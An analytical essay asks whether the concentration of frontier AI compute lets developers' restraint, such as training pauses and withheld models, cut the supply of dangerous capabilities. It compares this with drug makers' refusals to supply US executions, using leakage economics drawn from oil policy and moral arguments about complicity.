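# Does concentrated frontier compute give AI restraint the chokepoint that execution-drug makers had?

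## The question and the terms it needs

In the AI industry, restraint means a developer's or seller's own decision not to build, release or sell something it could. For example, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, disclosed on 30 November 2026 that the company had delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). Whether such a decision changes what the rest of the world can get from AI depends on who else can supply the same thing, and how soon.

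Only a few firms can train a frontier model, meaning a model at or near the highest capability reached at a given date, so one would expect their refusal to matter. But cheaper models soon gain the same capabilities. In November 2025, the second key update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert assessment chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones. Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model. The lag is the number of months between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its appearance in a following model.

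Drug makers that refused to supply US executions made the drugs hard to get for a time. When three large firms stopped selling face recognition to US police in 2020, other vendors kept selling it. The outcomes differed because the drug makers held a chokepoint, a place in a supply chain where one firm or a few can deny buyers the end use by refusing to supply them. The end use is what the buyer wants the product for, such as an execution or a face search. In AI it might be a working exploit, a piece of code that breaks into a computer through some flaw. Someone who wants an exploit doesn't need a frontier model if a cheaper one can write it. So concentration, the degree to which a few firms hold a market or resource, doesn't settle whether AI has a chokepoint.

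### How a model is made and sold

Today's leading AI models are neural networks, large webs of simple connected units. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight, and training adjusts the weights to improve the outputs. The finished weights are in effect the model. They are stored as a file, so anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which over 100 independent experts helped to write, divides developing and using an AI model into stages. In pre-training, developers expose the network to billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound to give it a broad base of information. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, they refine the model, for instance by training it further on chosen examples or by rewarding good answers and penalising bad ones.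 This stage needs less compute and more labour. Inference, which means running the finished model for a user, also takes compute, especially when the model works through intermediate steps before it answers. Building a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

A developer can then offer access in two ways. It can keep the weights on servers it controls and let customers send requests through a website or a programming interface (an API), which allows it to charge for each use, watch for abuse and close accounts. Or it can publish the weights, as Meta did with Llama 2 in July 2023. It then cannot cut off access or recall the copies, and users can remove the safeguards more easily and run the model where nobody monitors it.

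Keeping a model's weights private does not fully contain its capabilities, because other developers can use distillation, which means training one model (the student) on the outputs of a stronger one (the teacher). According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from leading ones. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reportedly spent about $10,000 on fine-tuning its V3 model with the help of outputs from its R1 model. That figure excludes V3's pre-training, so the student was already an expensive model before the fine-tuning. Distillation needs an existing teacher, so it cannot by itself push the frontier forward, but it can spread capabilities that frontier models already have.

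### The argument from concentration

The case for expecting restraint to work can be put in four premises, the last of which doubles as the conclusion:

1. Training a frontier model takes a very large amount of compute (computing power, mostly specialised chips in data centres).
2. Few firms have that much compute.
3. When few can supply a thing, refusal by those few cuts its supply.
4. So restraint at the frontier cuts the supply of dangerous capability.

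The first premise is well supported for the frontier at any given time. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) bases much of its case for governing AI through compute on this premise. Large training runs need thousands of chips and a lot of electricity, so outsiders can detect them. Chips are physical, so a supplier can withhold them, and computing power is easy to measure. Data, algorithms and trained models have none of these advantages, because people can copy and share them freely.

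Sastry and colleagues acknowledge exceptions, since algorithms and hardware keep improving and some narrow models could be dangerous on little compute. Based on figures in Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, took about a thousandth of the computation of GPT-3, a language model of the same period. Capability gains have also come increasingly from post-training and from compute at the time of use, so the size of the pre-training run has become a poorer guide to what a model can do. The evidence to look for here is how much followers spend to catch up.

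Whether the second premise holds depends on whether one counts chip makers, chip owners or model developers. Sastry and colleagues found extreme concentration in chip design, fabrication and the extreme-ultraviolet lithography that prints the finest circuits. Among owners of finished chips, the firms to count are the hyperscalers, the largest data-centre owners (Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle). Some model developers train on their own machines and others rent, so a developer's refusal to train is a different decision from a data-centre owner's refusal to rent, and one may be possible where the other is not. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes "a sizable number of actors that can build powerful AI", rather than two or three.

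The third premise is simple arithmetic immediately after a refusal, but other suppliers may then step in. Leakage is the share of the withdrawn supply that they replace. If the refusing firms withdrew 100 units and rivals added 70, leakage would be 70 per cent. The premise requires leakage to stay low for the end use, not just for the original product, because a buyer who finds a substitute has lost nothing that matters to him. The records of execution drugs and police face recognition show what happened after sellers refused.

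The fourth premise is the weakest of the four as it stands. It follows from the others only if dangerous capability exists nowhere but at the frontier, and Pilz and colleagues give a simple model of why that would be true only for a while. A developer invests *i* dollars. The state of hardware, H, determines how many operations the money buys, and the state of algorithms, A, determines how much performance those operations yield:

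p = A(H(i))

Both H and A improve over time. A fixed budget therefore buys more performance, which the paper calls the performance effect, and a given level of performance costs less to reach, which it calls the access effect. Costs can fall steeply. Training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. GPT-3 cost OpenAI at least $4.6 million in cloud compute in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match its performance for a tenth of the price.

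The biggest spender is the first to reach a given capability, such as finding and exploiting a certain class of software flaw. Later a company with a moderate budget can train a model that has it, and eventually an individual can. By then the biggest spender has moved on to something stronger. So it can be true every year that only a few firms can train a frontier model, even while many others can supply nearly every capability those firms have ever produced. This resolves the puzzle, but it also makes premise 4 false, at least if the premise doesn't specify a date.

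In the simplest version of the model, every developer benefits equally from better hardware and algorithms, and has only the models it trains itself. If the leader releases nothing, the followers still reach the same capability at the same time, so restraint only removes the leader's own supply until they catch up. That may still be worthwhile. Pilz and colleagues stress that society's chance to prepare defences comes before a harmful capability spreads, and a leader that keeps a capability from attackers can use the time to help defenders.

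Reality differs from the simple version in both directions. Leaders have raised their spending faster than others and publish less of what they learn, which lengthens the lag. But followers also use the leaders' published weights, train on their outputs, hire their staff and sometimes steal from them. Dependence is the share of a follower's progress that comes from the leader's models, outputs or published ideas. If dependence is high, a leader that stops supplying these things also slows its followers, so its restraint affects more than its own products. The simple version is about right when dependence is near zero. The relevant evidence includes measured lags, findings on distillation, and anything that shows what rivals did while a leader held back.

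### Three acts with different effects

"Restraint" covers several acts that are easily confused, partly because the press tends to call them all slowing down. The mildest is refusing a class of customers. A developer can do this at any time if it serves the model from its own machines, but not once it has published the weights. Governments rely on that control too. In June 2026, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest frontier models. An order is not restraint as defined above, but a company could choose to exclude a similar group. The remaining customers can still buy access, though, and can collect the model's outputs for distillation or pass them on.

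Withholding goes further. The developer finishes a model but limits who may use it. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the blog Tech Trenches, reports Amodei's statement that Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026 and probably gave up a good part of a lead of several months. Withholding keeps the model from most buyers and most would-be distillers. But the capability still exists, so the company can use it in its own research, and a capable thief might copy the weights.

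A training pause stops or delays the work that produces the next model, so there is no file to steal and no finished model to use in-house. It does not withdraw existing models, and Rojas notes that Anthropic's current models remained available during its delay. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), Amodei said smaller-scale research continued inside the company, which makes up some of the lost time. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, reports that in his group's modelling the six weeks delay the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. He adds that this is probably a slight underestimate. Nobody has measured the real delay.

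Judging the pause on supply alone would be unfair. Anthropic's stated purpose was to gain time to protect the weights from theft and to improve alignment (making the model's behaviour fit what its developers intend). A pause could achieve both without keeping any capability off the market. The argument from concentration makes the bigger claim that restraint can keep capabilities off the market, and only that claim needs a chokepoint.

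### One firm or all of them

Premise 3 is about all of "those few" refusing together, but most actual restraint comes from a single firm. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety work* that Amodei puts US frontier companies only a few months apart and Chinese models generally six to twelve months behind. If he is right, a company acting alone can keep off the market only what no rival will offer within those few months, unless its rivals depend on it or choose to follow its example.

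Anthropic has drawn the same distinction. In June 2026 it said that a pause would hold only if the leading developers took part and could credibly show that they had slowed, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. In September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) distinguished between a step his company would take alone (giving outside evaluators access much like an employee's), limits on the rate of progress that companies in democratic countries would agree among themselves, and coordination with authoritarian governments. He wrote that some agreements between companies are legally difficult and would need government support, and that pacing does not mean halting training.

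"All" also needs a boundary. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) reads this as an objection to America or Anthropic pausing while China does not. He wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if it included every relevant party. This seems a reasonable question, since someone can consistently reject a pause that leaves out China and favour one that includes every relevant party.

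Whether other firms join a pause may depend on what they believe about the firm that pauses first. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes a two-player model of an AI race, from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, with four possible outcomes: both players pause, both race, both prefer to pause but fear that the other will exploit it, or the leader pauses and the laggard sprints to catch up. Fear of exploitation is hard to allay when rivals cannot observe a pause, and Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic's own documents are the only source for both its original November date and the delay. Embedded evaluators might eventually provide independent verification. Anthropic has begun working with some, although thezvi doubts that they have received the full access the company promised.

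## When a refusal to sell cuts supply

Premise 3 was that when the few who can supply a thing refuse to sell it, its supply falls. How far it falls depends on more than the number of sellers. Sellers hold a chokepoint to the extent that they are few, nothing else serves the end use nearly as well, newcomers need a lot of time or money to enter the market, the sellers keep control over the product after they sell it, and they lose little by refusing. A concentrated market can fail any of these conditions, as some invented cases about tear gas show.

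Whether a refusal to sell cuts off a buyer depends on how many sellers would have to join it. Suppose three firms make 90 per cent of the world's tear gas, while thirty small factories make the rest and stand idle half the week. This market is concentrated by any usual measure, but a single government needs only a small fraction of world output. If the three big firms stopped selling to a government that gasses protesters, it could order from the small factories. Nearly all thirty-three sellers would have to refuse before it went without.

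Even a firm that sells all the tear gas has no chokepoint if the police can clear a square just as well with water cannon. Its chokepoint is brief if any pesticide plant could switch to making tear gas within a month. If a newcomer needed ten years and a billion dollars to start production, the firm's refusal to sell could cut supply for a decade.

The monopolist may also lose track of what it sells. If one of its wholesalers resells to the police the firm has refused, the firm can stop supplying that wholesaler, but first it has to find out which one it was. Sellers can keep control by forbidding resale in their contracts or by tracking each canister. They can also keep the product and sell only its use, as an AI developer does when customers access its model through an API.

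Finally, suppose police forces buy four-fifths of the monopolist's output. Refusing them might close the factory, and the owners can replace a manager who tries. A firm that gets half a per cent of its revenue from the police is much freer to refuse. The lost revenue affects whether a firm refuses and whether it is still refusing five years later, but not what a refusal does to the buyer.

### How much of the cut other sellers replace

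Climate economists have a method for this, because a country that stops pumping oil faces the same problem. *Supply-side climate policy in Norway* (Holtsmark, 2018) reviews research going back to the 1970s. When one country pumps less, the world price of oil rises. Consumers then use somewhat less, but producers elsewhere pump more, offsetting part of the cut. Economists call this carbon leakage.

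The size of the leakage depends on how strongly each side reacts to the price. The supply elasticity, eS, is the percentage by which the remaining sellers raise their output when the price rises by one per cent. The demand elasticity, eD, is the percentage by which buyers cut their purchases in response to the same rise (written here as a positive number). Set total supply at 1, and let *s* be the share of the sellers who do not refuse. The refusers then withdraw 1 − s. The price rises by some fraction *g* until the market balances again, which happens when the extra output and the forgone purchases together make up for what the refusers withdrew:

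1 − s = s·eS·g + eD·g

Leakage is the extra output divided by the withdrawn amount. The price rise cancels out:

L = s·eS·g / (1 − s) = s·eS / (s·eS + eD)

Total supply therefore falls by (1 − s)(1 − L).

Prest, Fell and colleagues (2023) derive a more general version, L = η/(η − ε), in *Estimating the Emissions Reductions from Supply-side Fossil Fuel Interventions*. η is the average supply elasticity of all producers, weighted by market share, and ε is the demand elasticity, which is negative. Sellers who refuse on principle don't respond to price, so their supply elasticity is zero and η becomes s·eS.

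The following numbers are illustrative and describe no real market. Demand elasticity is 0.5 throughout.

| Share that keeps selling (s) | Supply elasticity (eS) | Leakage (L) | Fall in total supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2 | 76% | about 5% |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 24% | about 15% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 67% | about 17% |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 17% | about 42% |

The top row is a crowded market. Sellers with a fifth of the supply withdraw, the others expand easily, and buyers lose little. In the bottom row, sellers with half the supply withdraw and the rest can barely expand, so total supply falls by 42 per cent. Supply falls in every row, so premise 3 is right about the direction. But the size of the fall depends on how easily the remaining sellers can expand, as well as on the refusers' share. If half the supply is withdrawn and the remaining sellers can expand easily, the total falls by 17 per cent.

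The formula is exact only for very small changes or for straight-line supply and demand curves. In the top row the price rises by less than 10 per cent, so the shape of the curves hardly matters. In the bottom row it rises by 83 per cent if the curves are straight. If the elasticities were constant instead, the price would rise by 169 per cent, leakage would be 22 per cent and supply would fall by 39 per cent. The supply estimate therefore changes fairly little with the choice of curve, while the price estimate doubles. There is no general reason to prefer one curve to the other. *Quantifying supply-side climate policies* (Ahlvik, Andersen and colleagues, 2026) uses a straight-line demand curve for oil, because a constant elasticity would imply that people still bought a lot of oil at prices where other fuels had become competitive.

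A bigger weakness is that *s* counts only current sellers, so the formula ignores a firm that could start selling next year. Using a higher supply elasticity for longer periods can allow for this, and the oil market shows how much that can matter. Ahlvik and colleagues estimated how companies responded to 84 reforms of oil production taxes between 2000 and 2019, then used the estimates to model the market up to 2100. If only the OECD countries, which are mostly rich, added 20 percentage points to their production taxes, producers elsewhere would replace 16–37 per cent of the cut in the first five years and 58–82 per cent by the end of the century. (The lower figures assume more elastic demand.) Existing conventional wells produce about the same whatever the tax, so at first only shale and other unconventional oil can respond. Later, the higher price pays for new exploration. A seller who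 looked only at the early years of a refusal would greatly overestimate its eventual effect.

The formula also assumes that each remaining seller reacts to the price in a fixed way. A large seller might instead hold back output to keep the price high, or expand to win the refuser's customers for good. Holtsmark reports a model by Fæhn and colleagues in which OPEC, the oil exporters' cartel, chooses its output to maximise profit. In that model, a Norwegian cut in oil extraction that removes one tonne of carbon dioxide at home lowers world emissions by only 0.353 tonnes. The supply elasticity outside OPEC and the demand elasticity are both 0.5, so for a small seller the simple formula would give leakage of about 50 per cent and leave a cut of half a tonne. The fuller model also includes consumers switching to gas and coal, and the emissions from extraction, which are higher in some other countries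 than in Norway. The AI frontier has only a handful of developers, so rivals are likely to behave strategically too, and nobody has a good estimate of whether that would raise or lower leakage.

Leakage figures for oil are hard to check. They come from models because, as Prest and colleagues point out, nobody can identify the barrel that one producer pumped because another left one in the ground. Their central estimates are that withdrawing a barrel avoids 40–50 per cent of its life-cycle emissions, after allowing for replacement by other producers. They reject the claim that leakage is 100 per cent. That would be true only if buyers ignored the price completely or other sellers would supply any amount at an unchanged price, and neither is plausible for oil.

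The second possibility is less far-fetched for software. Copying a downloadable model costs almost nothing, so once a capability is in an open-weight model, its supply can grow with little rise in price as long as there are chips to run it on. But before any rival has the capability, a higher price can't immediately increase the supply. Leakage in AI may therefore stay near zero until a rival catches up and then jump close to 100 per cent, which makes delay a better measure there than a fixed percentage.

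Leakage can be avoided even in oil. It works through the price, and according to Resources for the Future's *Partners, Not Rivals*, standard theory implies that it disappears if policy cuts demand by as many barrels as it cuts supply. The price then shouldn't rise, so other producers have no reason to expand. A lone seller can't bring this about unless the buyers, or a government with power over them, also reduce demand for the product.

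### Counting supply at the end use

After the maker of the anaesthetic thiopental withdrew it from the market, executions continued with another drug. Judged by the supply of thiopental alone, the withdrawal would have looked like a complete success. A refusal to sell should therefore be judged by its effect on the end use, here the number of executions.

Leakage figures can mislead because good substitutes lower them, even when those substitutes cause emissions of their own. Prest and colleagues imagine electric cars becoming so attractive that drivers would give up oil at the slightest rise in its price. Demand for oil is then perfectly elastic, and the formula gives zero leakage. Nobody pumps a replacement barrel, so the refusal to sell seems to work perfectly. But people still drive, and generating the electricity for their cars still causes emissions. Prest and colleagues therefore add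 a term for the emissions of whatever people use instead.

The same correction works for a refusal to sell. Let *m* be the share of the lost sales that buyers make up with a different product, and suppose that product does the job equally well. The end use then falls by

(1 − s)(1 − L)(1 − m)

In the bottom row of the table, supply of the product falls by 42 per cent. If buyers can replace nine-tenths of what they lost with something else, the end use falls by only about 4 per cent. The correction for substitution has been small for oil, because little else could power transport in the past and an electric car causes only a quarter to a third of the emissions of a petrol car per mile. There is no reason to expect it to be small for drugs or software.

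Another way to account for substitutes is to define the market by end use from the start. The tear-gas monopolist sells 100 per cent of the gas but may have 20 per cent of the market for clearing squares. Likewise, a frontier developer's share of the market for working exploits may be far smaller than its share of frontier models, because the exploit market includes cheaper models and people who write exploits for money.

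Deciding how broadly to define the end use takes some judgment. One can count executions and, more or less, working exploits. "Doing harm with computers" is so broad that no refusal could affect it much, and a seller looking for an excuse to sell would define the end use that way. Substitutes are also rarely perfect. If the second-best product is slower, more expensive or less reliable, the buyer still loses something, and counting that product as a full replacement understates the refusal's effect.

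### "If I don't sell, someone else will"

Sellers have long used leakage as a moral defence. When it emerged in 2014 that Hong Kong's police had used British-made tear gas on pro-democracy protesters, the British foreign secretary, Philip Hammond, said the gas was available from many sources around the world: "They could buy CS gas from the US." In *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm*, the political theorist Christensen calls this the inconsequence argument, which holds that the sale is permissible because the victims would have been no better off without it.

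The classic treatment is Jonathan Glover's 1975 paper *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*. His main example is a scientist who takes a job developing chemical weapons. The scientist admits that his country would do better without the programme, but says, correctly, that someone else would take the job. Glover also mentions supplying British arms to apartheid South Africa. He observes that if that defence works here, it works for almost anything, since somebody can always be found to be a hired killer or run a gas chamber. Yet he thinks people who judge acts by their consequences will find it very hard to refute. Kagan's *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011) describes the same difficulty, which is that consequentialism condemns an act only when the act makes a difference.

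One reply is that the sale usually does make a difference, because other sellers replace only part of what a refuser withdraws. The defence works only if leakage is 100 per cent. At 76 per cent, the figure for the crowded market above, almost a quarter of the withdrawn supply stays off the market.

Glover argues that where harm is a matter of degree, each contributor is responsible for a fraction of it, however small. In his example, a hundred armed bandits raid a village where a hundred people are eating, and each bandit takes one villager's bowl of a hundred beans. The next week they have scruples, so each takes a single bean from every bowl. No bandit has now done any villager a noticeable harm, but the villagers are just as hungry as before. The example counts against a seller who replies that a quarter of a small share, spread over thousands of victims, is too little for anyone to notice.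 But it only rebuts the claim that a small difference is no difference, so it doesn't apply if leakage is complete, because refusing to sell then makes no difference at all.

Even when other suppliers exist, a sale can also matter by getting weapons to the buyer sooner or at a lower price. Christensen argues that to show a sale to an oppressive government changes nothing, the seller has to know how much of which weapons the others can deliver, when and at what price, and whether their own governments might revoke the licences. If Britain sells to Bahrain more cheaply than the US would, the Bahraini government has money left over for more weapons. Buyers also normally pick a supplier for some advantage, such as quality or cost. Christensen therefore thinks we should presume a sale makes a difference until the evidence shows otherwise. This default, which puts the burden of proof on the seller,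 seems right. It is weakest for standard goods with many similar suppliers, where Hammond's answer may have been true.

A refusal can also affect what other people do. In Glover's example, a scientist who turns the job down on principle may make weapons work slightly less respectable among colleagues, and is free to do something more useful. The effect on others can build, as in a run on a currency, where each person who stops buying lowers confidence and leads others to stop. In the formula, a refusal that persuades other sellers to join lowers *s*. But Glover grants that side effects may favour taking the job if the scientist is obscure, has a large family to feed and has little chance of other work. A well-known company has a better chance of influencing others than an obscure scientist does, though its competitors may welcome its exit.

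Replacement may even make things worse. Talisman, a Canadian oil company, sold its stake in a Sudanese venture under pressure from human-rights campaigners, who objected that the revenue paid for the government's war. An Indian company that was less open to such pressure bought the stake. *The moral problem of worse actors* (Wisor 2014) discusses cases of this type. If each replacement unit does *h* times as much harm as the unit it replaces, refusing raises total harm when L × h is greater than 1. The replacement would have to be about 1.3 times as harmful at 76 per cent leakage, and about six times as harmful at 17 per cent. Amodei's worry that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first is an argument of this kind, so it depends both on how much worse those states would be and on how much of the withdrawn capability they would supply.

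The last reply is that taking part is wrong whatever its effect. Christensen discusses a case by the philosopher Victor Tadros in which a soldier is about to kill a villager and offers Jim, a passer-by, some jellybeans to do it instead. The villager dies either way, but surely it would be wrong for Jim to accept. Unlike Jim, arms dealers may only foresee the harm and not intend it. Christensen still finds some force in the objection that they exploit the victims by treating their vulnerability as a chance to make money.

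Glover is more sceptical. He discusses a principle from the novelist Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn, that even if a lie comes to rule the world, it should not do so through me. He admires people who live by it but doubts it is a good guide to action, since avoiding personal involvement in wrongdoing can leave other people worse off. He also thinks the principle relies on a doubtful moral difference between doing harm and letting it happen.

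Christensen's own answer is meant to satisfy consequentialists as well. People who learn that a foreign firm armed their oppressors may reasonably conclude that the firm places little value on their lives, and this insult, which he calls an expressed harm, hurts them. Even if another seller would have supplied the same weapons, the insult, unlike much of the physical damage, adds to what the victims would otherwise suffer. This may well be a sufficient reason to refuse a sale, but it does not support premise 3, because a firm can avoid insulting the victims even if the police still get just as many canisters.

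## Execution drugs: a sole maker withdraws

In 2010 the usual lethal injection in the United States used three drugs. The anaesthetic sodium thiopental made the prisoner unconscious, a second drug paralysed him, and potassium chloride stopped his heart. According to Correctional News' *Hospira Scraps Lethal Injection Drug*, 34 of the 35 states that executed prisoners by injection used thiopental, and Hospira was the only American company that made it. Even this concentration was not enough to give Hospira a chokepoint.

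### How the makers left the market

The Intercept's *Pfizer’s Death Penalty Ban Highlights the Black Market in Execution Drugs* reports that Hospira stopped making thiopental in August 2009 because a supplier no longer produced a crucial ingredient. The shortage delayed executions in California and Oklahoma in 2010. Hospira planned to restart production at its plant in Italy. After the human rights group Reprieve lobbied the Italian government, officials said they would not allow the drug to be exported if prisons might use it for executions. Hospira wanted to supply hospitals but said it could not give Italy that assurance because "we could not prevent the drug from being diverted to departments of corrections". It had no American plant that could make thiopental, so on 21 January 2011 it announced that it would no longer make the drug, as the Death Penalty Information Center's *Update on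 Lethal Injection as Sole U.S. Manufacturer of Key Drug Ceases* (2011) records.

This only partly fits the definition of restraint, since Hospira had meant to keep selling the drug. A foreign government set a condition that the company couldn't meet because it lost control of the drug after the first sale. American hospitals, like the prisons, lost their only domestic source of thiopental.

Some states had already found another anaesthetic, pentobarbital. Oklahoma switched to it in 2010 and had executed three prisoners with it by January 2011, when Ohio announced that it would use a single large dose. The injectable form also had only one US manufacturer, the Danish company Lundbeck. Lundbeck warned Georgia that the drug was not meant for executions, but Georgia used it on Roy Blankenship in June 2011. A reporter saw him jerk his head and lunge with his mouth open. A large group of doctors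 wrote in the medical journal *The Lancet* that they were "appalled at the inaction of Lundbeck". The company held talks with Reprieve and, within five months of learning about the executions, rebuilt its distribution system so that prisons could no longer buy the drug but patients who needed it for seizures still could.

European governments meanwhile restricted drug exports. Arizona and California had obtained thiopental from England in the autumn of 2010, and the British government then refused to allow exports of drugs for executions. The European Union was considering the same policy in January 2011, and that December it began requiring government permission to export thiopental, pentobarbital and similar anaesthetics.

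The last open-market source of execution drugs closed in May 2016, when Pfizer banned sales of several drugs for use in executions, including the sedative midazolam, the paralytic pancuronium bromide and potassium chloride. Pfizer had bought Hospira the year before, and with it several drugs that states used or wanted to use in executions. Scientific American's *Pfizer Ban on Lethal Drug Sales Complicates Executions in 20 States* reported that more than 20 states with multi-drug protocols would find executions harder to carry out. The ban hardly affected the six states with one-drug protocols, including Texas, Georgia and Missouri, because they mostly used pentobarbital, which Pfizer didn't make.

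### What made the refusals hold

Drug makers sell mostly to wholesalers, who resell to hospitals and pharmacies. A maker that refuses to sell to prisons can therefore still end up supplying executions. Pfizer dealt with this by binding its distributors to its policy against supplying executions. Robert Dunham, then director of the Death Penalty Information Center, told Scientific American that a distributor who broke the policy could be liable for breach of contract and could lose the right to sell any Pfizer medicine.

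This threat works because a prison sale is worth little compared with the wholesaler's other business with the maker, but it depends on the maker's ability to find out who sold. Suppose a wholesaler would make $5,000 on a sale to a prison and makes $5 million a year on Pfizer's other products. If the chance of discovery is one per cent, the expected loss is $50,000, ten times the gain from the sale. If the chance is one in ten thousand, the expected loss is only $500 and the sale is profitable.

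Refusing cost the makers little. California estimated the drugs for one execution at $4,193. At that price, the 43 executions of 2011 would have brought in about $180,000 for all the country's suppliers combined. Pfizer takes in tens of billions of dollars a year. Bad publicity among the doctors who prescribe a company's medicines could easily cost it more than all those execution sales. Lundbeck did have to redesign its distribution without cutting off patients. Hospira lost the most relative to its sales, because it could not supply hospitals while keeping the drug from prisons and so gave up the whole product.

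Campaigners made it easier for later companies to refuse. Maya Foa of Reprieve told The Intercept that she had worked with about two dozen other drug companies by the time Pfizer acted, and that Pfizer's case went much more smoothly than Lundbeck's because others had already worked out what to do. Supporters of the death penalty criticised Pfizer's decision. Kent Scheidegger of the Criminal Justice Legal Foundation, a victims' rights organisation, said the company had "caved in to pressure".

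Governments stopped sellers who were willing to sell, which campaigners could not do. British export controls applied to all wholesalers, including those that cared little about their reputation. American agencies also enforced import law. The Drug Enforcement Administration seized Georgia's thiopental in 2011, and in 2015 the Food and Drug Administration impounded a shipment from India that Texas and Arizona had ordered. An AI developer that withholds a model would benefit from similar legal backing.

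### How states got drugs anyway

Before these controls took hold, states bought execution drugs abroad. Georgia's supply came from Dream Pharma, a wholesaler that rented space at the back of a driving school in West London. Arizona bought from the same firm and passed part of its shipment to California. Nebraska bought thiopental in India. According to The Intercept, an Indian salesman with no pharmaceutical background sold drugs to at least four states in violation of US federal law.

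After pentobarbital became hard to get, several other states switched to midazolam, a sedative, as the first of three drugs. Witnesses in Arizona and Oklahoma saw prisoners twist on the gurney for several minutes, but the Supreme Court upheld Oklahoma's use of the drug by five votes to four in 2015. In many states, adopting a new protocol took months or longer because it required formal proposals, public comment and often a court case. Elsewhere, prison officials could switch almost immediately.

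States got around the refusals mainly by turning to compounding pharmacies, which mix medicines to order. These pharmacies face looser rules than drug manufacturers, and by 2016 most states that regularly executed prisoners relied on them. A state needs only a few doses a year, so one willing pharmacy can be enough.

A small pharmacy is vulnerable to bad publicity, though. In the autumn of 2013 the public learned that Woodlands Compounding Pharmacy, near Houston, had supplied pentobarbital to Texas. The owner complained of hate mail and asked the state to return the drugs. States responded to the risk of publicity by hiding their suppliers. In March 2013 Georgia made the identity of anyone who makes, compounds or supplies execution drugs a "confidential state secret", and its supreme court upheld the law the following year. A similar Texas law took effect in September 2015, and by May 2016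 about a dozen states had such laws.

Officials defended secrecy as protection against violence, although The Intercept found almost no evidence of threats. Virginia's governor, Terry McAuliffe, gave a more convincing reason when he argued that manufacturers would not do business with the state if it revealed their names. Secrecy also weakens the makers' contracts. Dunham said the laws had kept manufacturers from learning how states obtained their products. In the wholesaler example, the state's secrecy makes discovery unlikely enough for the sale to be worth the risk. Suppliers may not even know how a drug will be used. In 2014 a Louisiana hospital sent prison officials 20 vials of the painkiller hydromorphone without knowing what they were for.

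Money was a smaller obstacle. Records that the ACLU of Northern California obtained in 2016 show that a compounding pharmacy quoted California between $133,080 and $150,000 per execution, more than thirty times the state's public estimate. California has not carried out an execution since. Even the higher figure is modest compared with the added cost of seeking a death sentence. The Death Penalty Information Center's *Facts about the Death Penalty* (2024) cites a review of studies from 15 states that put this added cost at just over $700,000 per case on average.

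A state that has already spent that much probably won't abandon an execution over the price of the drugs, so its demand elasticity is close to zero. Leakage then approaches 100 per cent if the remaining sellers respond to price at all. A refusal can therefore work only by leaving the state with no willing seller, or with none it can legally use.

States could also give up drugs altogether. Alabama authorised nitrogen gas in 2018, according to the Death Penalty Information Center's *Executions Overview*, and turned to it after botching several executions, so the shortage was not its only reason. Scripps News' *A look at the history of firing squad executions in the US* reports that five states allow firing squads, that South Carolina used one three times in 2025, and that Idaho passed a law in March 2025 making shooting its primary method. But these alternatives account for few executions.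 Comparing the Center's February 2024 figures with its *Facts About the Death Penalty* (2026), dated May 2026, shows that states carried out 82 executions in between, 72 by lethal injection, seven by gas and three by shooting. Most states that lost access to one drug switched to another or found a new supplier.

The replacements were often worse for the prisoner. Arizona executed Jeffrey Landrigan in 2010 with imported thiopental that had almost certainly expired. He died with his eyes open, and his lawyer concluded that he had been conscious while the other two drugs paralysed him and stopped his heart. Foa herself warned in 2016 that buying from unnamed pharmacies could lead to more botched executions. These cases don't establish how often executions went wrong before the shortage, but they suggest that replacing a drug can make each execution more harmful. Someone who wants fewer executions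 may accept this risk, but the refusal to supply the drug may only have made things worse for prisoners who were executed anyway.

### Which states stopped, and for how long

Ohio is the clearest case of a state that stopped executing people. By May 2016 it had executed 53 people and was already delaying executions because it lacked drugs. It executed only three more in the next ten years. Newsday (2025) reports that Governor Mike DeWine postponed all five executions scheduled for 2025 until 2028 because, he said, the state could not obtain drugs. In January 2026, Death Penalty Focus' *Eighteen executions are scheduled this year, beginning this month* (2026) predicted that none of the six executions Ohio had planned for that year would go ahead.

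A shortage alone may not explain why Ohio stopped executions. Neighbouring Indiana had the same difficulty in 2016 and has since executed several people by injection. A governor keener on executions might have found a supplier, and the Death Penalty Information Center lists Ohio among the states with a moratorium. A shortage can be the real obstacle, or it can give a reluctant politician an acceptable reason to do nothing. The refusals to supply the drugs had an effect in either case, but in the second that effect also depended on the buyer's reluctance.

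Nebraska carried out one execution in 2018 and had no drugs for another in 2023. Idaho set five execution dates for Gerald Pizzuto, who claimed the state knew it lacked the means to carry them out. A federal judge paused the last of those dates and gave him a hearing. Idaho's new firing-squad law may remove that obstacle, but the state had not executed anyone under it by May 2026.

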